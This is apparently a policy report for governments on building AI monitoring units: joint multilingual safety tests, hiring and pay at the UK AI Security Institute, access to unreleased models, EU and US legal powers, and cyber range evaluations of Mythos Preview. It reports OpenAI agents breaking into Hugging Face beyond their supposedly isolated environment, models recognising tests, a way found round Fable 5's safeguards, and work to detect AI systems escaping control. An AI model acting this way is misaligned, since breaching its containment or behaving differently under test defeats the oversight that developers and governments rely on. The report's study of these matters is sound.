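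Countries often found an institute before they can test models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier AI at the end of August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions and organisation but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information, so it would miss secret testing. Readers might suspect that it flatters China, because researchers at Beijing's AI safety institute helped to write it, but the chair of the EU's Scientific Panel, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-led the programme behind it. The overall result is plausible because a government can announce an institute quickly but then needs a year or more to find people who can test a model.

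### What a country without a frontier developer gains from joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, another name change that removed the word "safety". Several members, such as Kenya, have no company near the frontier.

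The network's second joint exercise, in early 2025, examined whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. Singapore's institute led the work. The participants chose two open-weight models, so nobody needed a developer's permission. They tested the models in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. Both an AI model and people judged the answers.

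The safeguards varied in strength between languages and types of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, which matters for any institute that hopes to save money by automating the grading. The participants concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture, because a literal translation may not be something a speaker of the language would ask. They also wanted clearer instructions for the human judges.

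Small differences between languages in such an exercise mean little. If the organisers spread the prompts evenly, each language had 600 to 700, or about 130 for each type of harm. If a model refuses 80% of 130 prompts, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. A government that wants to know whether models help with fraud, for example, more readily in its own language than in English would need several hundred prompts on fraud.

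The exercise was still worthwhile for Kenya. A developer in California has less reason to test Kiswahili than English, and British or American testers may not have the speakers to do it well. By supplying speakers, a country like Kenya gets results it could not find in a system card. It also gets prompts it can reuse on later models and some practice in running a test to a common standard. None of this requires a large laboratory or access to a company's secrets.

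The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain led the tests on cybersecurity. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Participants focused on how to test agents and did not try to rank models. This focus helps a new institute because its staff can learn from experienced testers' mistakes before spending money on their own tests.

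Joint tests cannot replace access to unreleased models. They also do not amount to monitoring, because each exercise so far has covered a new question. The named participants in the second and third exercises did not include the United States, although most of the leading developers are American. A country that wants to track how results in its own language change over time should keep the prompts and repeat the test on its own whenever a leading open-weight model is released.

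Some governments want a permanent international body. Finland and Norway lead an initiative to create one that would monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the initiative, and the EU supports it. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Both were still proposals in November 2026, and the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitoring network that could start with charitable funding. It would search public traces, such as conversations that users post online or unexpected connections between servers, for signs of AI systems operating outside human control. National institutes would help it get data that is not public. The idea should appeal to countries without a frontier AI developer, because the first stage needs no company's consent. However, when the proposal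 appeared in June 2026, nobody had tested its methods on a confirmed case of lost control, and the network would not have access to many of the most revealing records, such as a developer's internal logs. A small country that joined would still need a few technical staff of its own to supply knowledge of local languages and systems and to tell ministers which warnings concern them.

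## Hiring and keeping technical staff

A monitoring unit competes with AI companies for staff and can rarely match their pay. AISI has nevertheless hired more than 100 technical people since 2023. It pays well above normal civil service rates, and the regulator of civil service hiring lets it skip some of the usual steps.

### Roles for teams of 5, 30 and 100

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has two main kinds of researcher. Research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and draw the conclusions, and research engineers build the software that runs the experiments, according to *Misuse Red Team*, an AISI job advert that closed in September 2026.

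A unit also needs scientists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, because a machine learning expert usually can't tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. Forecasters estimate what models will be able to do in a year or two. Policy translators explain results to officials and bring back their questions. The AI Security Institute advertised for "a seasoned Whitehall operator" to translate between its technical work and politicians.

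The mix below is an estimate, which a unit should adjust to its own questions.

| Role | Team of 5 | Team of 30 | Team of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineers | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Machine-learning scientists | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Domain scientists (cyber, biology) | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| Forecasters and data analysts | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Policy translators | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Security and IT | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Management, recruitment, legal and finance | 0 | 5 | 23 |

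A team of five would suit our health ministry. A machine-learning scientist would lead it and design the test of hospital software, two engineers would run the test, and a security specialist would check whether the flaws that the model reports are real. A policy translator would brief the minister. The ministry's existing lawyers and personnel officers can handle the remaining work, and the ministry can use other people's forecasts. At least two people should know how to run each test, because one resignation would remove a fifth of the team.

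A team of 30 can have three specialists in cyber and three in biology, so it can keep testing when one of them is ill. Larger units need more support staff. AISI had about 200 staff in June 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, so nearly half did non-technical work. Some of that work, such as security, can't wait until the unit is large, because a unit that leaks a company's unreleased model or test results will struggle to get the next model. AISI was advertising for a chief information security officer by January 2024, two months after it opened, as WiredGov reported.

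### What governments and developers pay

Top researchers at frontier companies can earn seven or even eight figures a year in dollars, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Public employers offer far less, and their pay varies widely. A post in national-security research engineering at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, pays less than the lowest research grade at the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's best-paid post is the one in its *Chief Research Officer* advert.

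| Post | Yearly pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute, national-security research engineering | £57,000–£62,000 | October 2026 |
| AISI researcher, Level 3 (lowest) | £65,000–£75,000 | September 2026 |
| AISI researcher, Level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | September 2026 |
| AISI researcher, Level 7 (highest) | £145,000 | September 2026 |
| AISI Director | £100,000–£162,500 | June 2026 |
| AISI Chief Research Officer | £230,000–£240,000 | June 2026 |
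| Outside expert hired temporarily by the US government | Up to about $163,000 | 2025 |
| Top researcher at a frontier developer | $1 million or more | 2025 |

At the October 2026 exchange rate, £145,000 is about $193,000, which is more than the American pay ceiling for temporary experts but less than a fifth of what a top researcher earns at a developer. The pay gap with developers is smaller for most recruits, because few evaluation engineers could earn a million dollars a year. People from universities and non-profits also give up less when they join a government.

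Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite its lower salaries. AISI can offer them early access to models from several competing companies, which a job at one of those companies would rarely provide. Its staff can also publish some of their work. CAISI probably became less appealing to such people when the administration stopped it from publishing assessments.

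AISI adds a "technical allowance" to researchers' normal civil service salaries. At Level 5, for example, the base salary is £61,620 and the allowance is £43,380 to £53,380. The ministry can therefore compete for engineers without changing the pay scale for everybody else.

But the employer's pension contribution, 28.97%, applies only to the base salary. A Level 7 researcher gets about £21,600 a year towards a pension, compared with £42,000 if the contribution applied to the full salary. The allowance can also hide a pay freeze. In 2025 an AISI advert, *Research Scientist*, listed a Level 3 base salary of £35,720. By September 2026 the base had risen to £39,850, but total pay was still £65,000 to £75,000 because the allowance had shrunk by the same amount.

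Supplements can cause resentment too. The Ministry of Justice's *Deputy Director* advert offers £81,000 to £117,800 for running the ministry's cybersecurity team. A Level 6 researcher at AISI, who may manage nobody, earns £125,000 to £135,000. AISI's Chief Research Officer earns at least £67,500 more than its Director, although the two are supposed to lead it as equals.

### Faster recruitment

British departments must normally hire through fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. In 2024 AISI asked the regulator for another way to hire AI specialists, who were used to starting a job about a week after applying (Civil Service Commission, *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, 2026).

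The Commission gave AISI "class approvals". *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) explains that these let a department get permission for several appointments at once, under set conditions, before it knows whom it will appoint. AISI's conditions covered the types of role and required technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission first allowed a small number of appointments, then raised the limit as AISI reported on how it was using the approvals. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

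Hiring speed matters because posts sit empty while the unit looks for replacements. Suppose staff stay two years on average, and the unit starts looking for a replacement when somebody leaves. If hiring takes six months, each post is filled for 24 months out of every 30, and a unit of 100 posts has about 20 vacancies at any time. If hiring takes one month, the unit has four vacancies.

The scheme also weakens protection against favouritism. A unit that hires quickly may rely on its staff's contacts and end up with people from the same few companies and research groups. The Commission publishes exceptions only for senior posts, at Pay Band 2 and above. AISI's highest base salary for researchers is below the starting pay for Pay Band 1, so the published list probably leaves out most researchers. The Commission and AISI, which designed the scheme, both call it a success, but an independent review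 would be more convincing.

AISI can also recruit more widely than an American agency. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Clearance for secret work usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten, but many roles need neither clearance. In the United States, only citizens can get a security clearance, while most people with AI doctorates are foreign-born, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

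### Borrowed and temporary staff

Fixed terms attract people who want to serve for a year or two without becoming career officials. They also bring in recent experience of building models. The drawback is constant recruitment, since a unit of 100 whose staff stay two years has to hire 50 people a year.

In a secondment, another employer lends somebody to the unit and takes them back afterwards. American agencies can borrow people from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres for two years, and extend the loan by up to two more. The lender can keep paying the salary, so a secondment may cost the agency almost nothing. However, the law excludes companies, which employ most of the people with experience of frontier AI. The exclusion is sensible for a testing unit, because people shouldn't evaluate their own employer's models.

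AISI also takes civil servants on loan from other departments (AI Security Institute, *Research Engineer, AISI*). Their home department must agree to release them before they apply. Loans work well for finding policy translators, who know how government works and can take what they learn back to their own departments, but not for finding AI researchers, because other departments have so few.

Some good scientists will join only if they can keep a university post. Yarin Gal remained an associate professor at Oxford when he became research director of the Frontier AI Taskforce. A shared post gives the unit a senior scientist and a link to that scientist's students, but both employers compete for the scientist's time. AISI's careers page now lists Gal as a former research director.

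Fellowships are better suited to people at the start of their careers. The unit can watch a fellow work for some months before offering a permanent job. Fellowships also attract many applicants. The Federation of American Scientists chose its 2026 AI safety fellows from 3,700. But fellows need supervision from experienced staff, whom the unit is short of, and many fellows leave just as they become useful.

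### Turnover and conflicts of interest

Most of the evidence on turnover concerns individual departures. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has left that post, and in June 2026 AISI was recruiting a Director and a Chief Research Officer at the same time. It asked candidates for Director to expect to stay at least three years and candidates for Chief Research Officer at least one year, though neither expectation is binding. In September the Cabinet Office announced the appointment of AISI's chief technology officer as Vice-Chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, and a number had left by late 2025.

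Staff may leave for reasons other than pay, such as stress. Several AISI employees have taken sick leave because of stress, according to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. Four other people said that tight deadlines for testing models affected staff. These few cases don't show how common the problem is. But a unit that tests models just before release can't choose its own deadlines, so it should have enough people to let some rest after each test.

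Staff also move between companies and government. AISI's researchers include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who know how these companies build and test models. Some may still own shares in a former employer or hope to return, which would give them a reason to judge its models leniently.

The Taskforce's appointees were subject to the science ministry's conflict-of-interest policy and, when they left, to the business appointment rules, which restrict the jobs that former British officials can take. American law is stricter. Federal employees commit a crime if they work on a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of a company they are negotiating a job with. After leaving government, they may never represent anyone before it on a specific matter they played a substantial part in as officials.

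Nobody in a unit should test a model made by a company whose shares they own or with which they are discussing a job. In a team of five, this rule could leave nobody available to test a leading model, so a small unit should avoid recruiting mainly from one developer. Ties to a developer can also cause political problems. Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at CAISI partly because he had worked at Anthropic.

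### Specialists on call for a crisis

The Institute for Law & AI thinks the United States also needs surge capacity, meaning outside specialists who already have security clearances and are ready to serve in a crisis. In one of its scenarios, hackers steal a model that is good at biological design and put it online. The government would need experts within days or weeks to judge the danger. Even the quicker federal hiring routes usually take three to six months, and the highest clearances take at least six months and often a year or more.

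Its most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would recruit and clear reservists in advance, train them in joint exercises, and let them keep their normal jobs until it called them up. They would serve as "special government employees", a status for people who work for the government on no more than 130 days a year, and could keep their outside salaries. Agencies could also sign contracts with outside organisations before a crisis and then order work under them within weeks.

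The institute argues for relying on outsiders because they keep up with the technology by working on it, and because the government can call on different skills for different crises. It also argues that permanently employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be "prohibitively expensive for federal budgets" and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings.

British spending suggests that a government can afford hundreds of permanent specialists if it doesn't try to match company pay. Three hundred people in the middle of AISI's Level 5 range would cost £33 million a year in salaries and about £5 million in pension contributions. AISI's extra £120 million, if spread over three years, would cover this, but not payroll taxes or computing power. In the United States, 200 people at the $163,000 ceiling would cost about $33 million a year in salaries, a third of the $100 million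 a year that the CAISI bill's sponsor thinks the centre needs.

Matching the companies' pay would be much more expensive. At $1 million each, 300 people would cost $300 million a year, or 30 times CAISI's budget. But Britain's October 2026 package for AI security totaled about $800 million, so a rich government could afford $300 million a year for a few years. Pay ceilings are therefore a stronger reason than budgets to doubt that governments can match company pay, though governments could choose to raise the ceilings.

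A reserve is still worth having because it is cheap. A new Top Secret clearance costs an American agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 300 reservists would cost roughly $1.5 million, plus training and pay when they serve. But reservists can't replace permanent staff. They would not run the same tests month after month, so they would have no earlier results of their own to compare with a suspicious new one. American guidance also requires agencies to employ enough experts to evaluate a contractor's work.

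Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the people who knew those agents best worked for OpenAI. If they had been reservists, they would normally have been barred from an investigation that could affect their employer's finances. Employees of rival companies might also have had a stake in the result, and any company may refuse to lend experts it needs. The first reservists should therefore come mainly from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres. Many people at the research centres already have security clearances.

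## Getting access to models and company information

A unit's staff can test only what a developer chooses or is legally required to show them. There are roughly five levels of access.

| Level | What the testers get | What a government can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The model that any customer can buy, with its safeguards on | What ordinary users and unskilled attackers can do with it now |
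| Early interface access | The same connection, some days or weeks before release | Which defences need work before attackers have the model |
| Safeguards switched off | A version that answers dangerous requests | What the model could do for someone who gets past the safeguards |
| Internal reasoning or weights | The full text that a model writes while working out an answer, or its trained parameters | Whether the model recognised the test, and what a thief could make of it with further training |
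| Training and internal use | Company records, incident reports and answers from staff | What the model learned from, how the company already uses it, and what has gone wrong |

Suppose our health ministry runs its hospital test as an ordinary customer, and a new model finds two of the twenty planted flaws. The result is hard to interpret because the model may have refused to look for the rest. The developer then supplies a version with the safeguards switched off, and this version finds eleven. The first score is a fair guide to what a casual user could do, and the second to what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. The ministry needs both scores to judge how much the safeguards help.

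Published results can mislead readers who don't know which version of a model the testers used. Woodward and Rogoyski explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that in July 2026, AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with American models whose system-level safeguards the two agencies had disabled. The versions of the American models that customers use would probably have refused more of the tasks.

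Testing without safeguards is also risky. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated environment. A government that asks for this level of access needs secure computers and people to watch what the model does.

The value of early access depends on how quickly a government can act. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in October 2026 that a central service had helped to cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A department that gets a model two weeks before release can fix the weaknesses it finds with the model in time if repairs take eight days. If repairs take 50 days, attackers will have the model for about five weeks before they are finished.

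Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary of it. Testers who read the full reasoning may discover that the model recognised the test, which they could not learn from a score. If testers have the model's weights (its trained parameters), they can also train it further or ask it classified questions without the developer seeing them. But they then have to protect the weights from foreign intelligence services that would like to steal them. A unit with no classified questions to ask would usually do better to run its experiments on the developer's computers.

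Whittlestone and Clark assumed in 2021 that governments would see no more than an ordinary customer. This was reasonable because they wanted to measure things like bias and the spread of AI through the economy, which show up in products on sale. The units founded in 2023 were more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which could cause harm from the day a model was released. They asked for models earlier and without safeguards because testing the public product would come too late and might understate the danger.

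### Voluntary access in Britain

AISI's early access to models depends on voluntary agreements with developers, which have worked better than MPs once feared. In May 2024 the Commons science committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations given access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI had gained no legal powers in the meantime, so this improvement is good evidence that a government can get substantial access through developers' goodwill.

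Outsiders cannot easily check how complete AISI's access is. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a question from January 2026 about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The government replied that it does not give a running commentary on testing. A company could therefore break a promise to AISI without the public finding out.

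Parliament has had trouble getting answers too. On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. According to Byrne's letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), AISI then offered a date when members would be away.

### The interruption of September 2026

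The US government had already shown in June that it could cut off foreign users at short notice. Amazon had told officials that one of its researchers had found a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, as Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The Commerce Department then required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

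Two weeks later the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access (published by CNA as *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*). In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

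On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. It did not let AISI test the model before release, although it gave access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of such testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

De Zoete acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a passage quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he said the models it could test represented "industry-wide capability jumps". That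 may well have been true of those models, but a unit without access to a leading model can't tell whether that model is the next jump.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early tests of Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had reviewed each model first.

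A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. British officials publicly played down the effect, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing was awkward for the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who had been in New York that week promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety.

Britain had few commitments it could enforce. A year earlier, it had agreed a memorandum of understanding with the United States on technology cooperation. Both governments said they "intend" to use their expertise in evaluations for their collective security, but this does not entitle AISI to access any particular model.

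The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites an 11 October report in The Telegraph that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Narayan had lobbied for the change. He also credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had helped ministers and technology executives talk, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain regained access through diplomatic connections that many countries don't have.

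On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident this would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It lasted longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched without AISI's involvement 40 days before the Telegraph's story. Narayan named only one of the models under test, so it is unclear whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1. The model he named is Google's, which makes it weak evidence that access is back to normal, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

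A better agreement with Anthropic could have made the interruption easier to deal with, although it would not have stopped the White House. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 without explaining why. An agreement could require a developer to say in writing when it is withholding a model and at whose request, so that ministers know whether to take the matter up with the company or with its government. It should also specify which versions the unit gets, how many days before release it gets them, and what it may publish.

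### What EU law allows

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission doesn't need a developer's consent. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on its training and testing ready for the AI Office. If the model counts as a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute, the developer must also evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, in four steps:

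1. It can request the documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. Before sending it, the Office may open what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the developer.
2. It can evaluate the model if the information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can use outside experts and demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.
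3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds include breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading answers and refusing access to the model. The developer can defend itself before the decision and challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

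For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, a serious sum even for a company of that size. The second step is broad enough to cover a model without its safeguards, and perhaps its internal reasoning or weights, though a developer might contest such a demand in court.

All the Commission's known uses of these powers since August have been requests for information, including questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Starting with requests is sensible because the law allows a compliance evaluation only when the information is insufficient. As a result, nobody yet knows how quickly a developer would hand over a model if the Commission demanded it.

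These powers are weakest before release, when AISI's agreements are most useful. The Act applies to models on the EU market and generally exempts testing before they reach it. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise the Office a safety report on each of their most capable models, but the report may not arrive until the model goes on sale. A model that only American organisations can use probably falls outside the Act. If so, the Commission could not have used its powers to obtain Mythos 5.1 in September either.

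### American reporting duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Ordinary customers don't have access to this information. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

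The law gives the emergency office no power to demand a model, so the office has to judge the company's tests from the company's own summary, without being able to repeat them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the EU's. The law also does not cover incidents below its threshold, apparently including the attack on Hugging Face.

At the federal level, companies face no statutory penalties for ignoring the Super Intelligence Force's demand for incident reports, but a company that may need an export licence for its next model has a strong reason to comply.

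### Should AISI have legal powers?

Companies that face fines may share less than they do now. An engineer who would have explained a strange result over the phone may have to ask a lawyer first, and the company may supply only what the request lists, on the last day allowed. This is a strong argument against compelling access to unreleased models, because testers working to a deadline need the developer's help as well as its model. The argument is weaker for information about training, much of which companies already refuse to disclose, and it doesn't apply to a developer that offers no voluntary access.

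The EU may eventually provide some evidence on whether the worry about lost goodwill is justified, but after four months of enforcement it is too early to tell. If developers keep giving AISI unreleased models but refuse them to the AI Office, the worry will look justified, although the difference could also reflect AISI's larger technical staff.

The September episode shows that goodwill is fragile, but it is a poor argument for a British law compelling access. Such a law could not have removed the obstacle, which was the American government. Anthropic would have been caught between a legal duty in Britain and a request from the White House or, in June, an American licence requirement. An American company can leave the British market far more easily than it can defy its own government. A statute would be more useful against a developer that withholds a model for commercial reasons.

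Several proposals would go some way towards statutory powers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator, guided by broad principles, to oversee the most advanced AI development. It notes that the government elected in 2024 had promised to address the lack of rules on frontier development but had not done so by July 2025. On 23 September 2026, the day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit it to any of them.

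In September 2026, Alex Sobel MP introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that goes much further. It would ban artificial superintelligence and set up a system to monitor and restrict the "precursors" needed to build it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Officials would struggle to monitor precursors without information from developers, so the bill would probably lead to the kind of powers AISI lacks. But bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support.

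The government's plans are narrower. Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and ensure that serious incidents "can be properly reviewed". This could give officials information about failures, but the announcement includes no right for AISI to test models. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that success would depend on which organisations the reporting duty covers and how the law defines an incident. He also wanted developers to monitor agents while they run, since companies have reported some breaches months late.

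Britain should probably require information by law and keep voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. Developers would have to report incidents, training compute and significant internal use. The government would also have a reserve power to demand access to any model on sale in Britain if voluntary access failed. A separate regulator, such as the one Ritchie and colleagues propose, could enforce these duties, so that AISI staff would not have to fine companies whose engineers they ask for help. Britain would then be slower than the EU to turn a test result into a penalty, but AISI has more to lose from a breakdown in trust.

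### Countries without a frontier developer

Although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, the country's access to models depends on American decisions. Most countries are in a weaker position. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier AI as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from an ally. They doubt that many countries can escape this dependence by building their own models, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and the cost of the most advanced models at least doubles each year. Britain is investing £1.6 billion in its own AI firms and hardware. That may be good industrial policy, but it is unlikely to produce a model that could replace the leading American ones.

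They recommend a combination of measures instead, including negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models and capacity shared between neighbouring countries. Both the developer and the American government have to guarantee access, since either can block it. A small country will need to offer something in return, such as testers who speak its language or a realistic copy of its hospital network.

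Open-weight models are the easiest for such a country to test, because it can download the weights and run them without safeguards or anyone's permission. It still needs enough computing hardware. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each, enough to fill the memory of 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones in cyber ability, so testing them reveals less about the most advanced attacks. And since Chinese companies now lead in releasing open-weight models, a country that relies on them may depend less on the US government but more on China's.

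A country can also get test results from an ally with better access. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and good practice in evaluation. This requires little of Australia, but AISI may owe developers confidentiality about unreleased models, and it can share findings only on models it has been able to test. In early September, for example, it would have had no test results of its own on Mythos 5.1 to share.

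## Testing frontier models in-house

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). AISI has run the same test on many models, using a network it calls The Last Ones, and has published the number of attempts so outsiders can judge how strong the evidence is.

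### The threat and the tasks

The threat here is an attacker who already has access to part of a company's network and leaves an AI model to carry out the rest of the attack. AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, at first by questioning chatbots and then with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text. By spring 2026 it had 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

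Puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI first adapted public challenges but found them too simple and unrealistic, with little to represent defenders watching the network. So it began building its own ranges (simulated networks), starting from its analysis of how people might use AI to do harm.

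The Last Ones has about 20 computers in four subnetworks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI left a route through for the model to find. Nobody defends the network, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. A health ministry whose hospitals have security staff on duty at night would need a harder test.

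### The human baseline

AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, or about half a week of skilled work, to complete the 32-step attack. A minister is more likely to understand the time estimate than the number of steps.

The estimate is rough, however. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. The six longest tasks, of eight hours or more, have only a few human timings. Timing one person on a 20-hour range takes two and a half working days, and another person might finish in half that time.

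Models also struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. So a model that finishes The Last Ones may not be able to do other jobs that take people 20 hours.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. If they do it badly, the model may score low only because it ran out of computing budget, and an attacker with more money could get a better result.

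AISI let each run of The Last Ones use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still making progress near the limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, measured how results on seven benchmarks changed when models had larger token budgets, could summarise earlier work when it grew too long, and could submit more than one answer. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. All ten models that attempted AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

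The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The capture-the-flag result matters more to a monitoring unit because it means a low cyber score on a small budget is weak evidence of safety.

Testers must also decide whether to tell the model when an answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model got this feedback and 9 when it didn't. Feedback is fair in a hacking test because an attacker can see whether the attack worked. A patient asking a chatbot for a diagnosis usually can't tell whether the answer is right, so a test of medical advice should not include feedback.

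Large token budgets make it harder to compare results over time. AISI limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens when it measures trends, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. A unit should probably test models on a small fixed budget to follow the trend and on a large one to estimate the danger.

### What ten runs can prove

A model may take a different route each time, so testers repeat the attack. In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

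It would be easy to conclude that the model's ability had doubled, but ten runs are too few to show that. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well:

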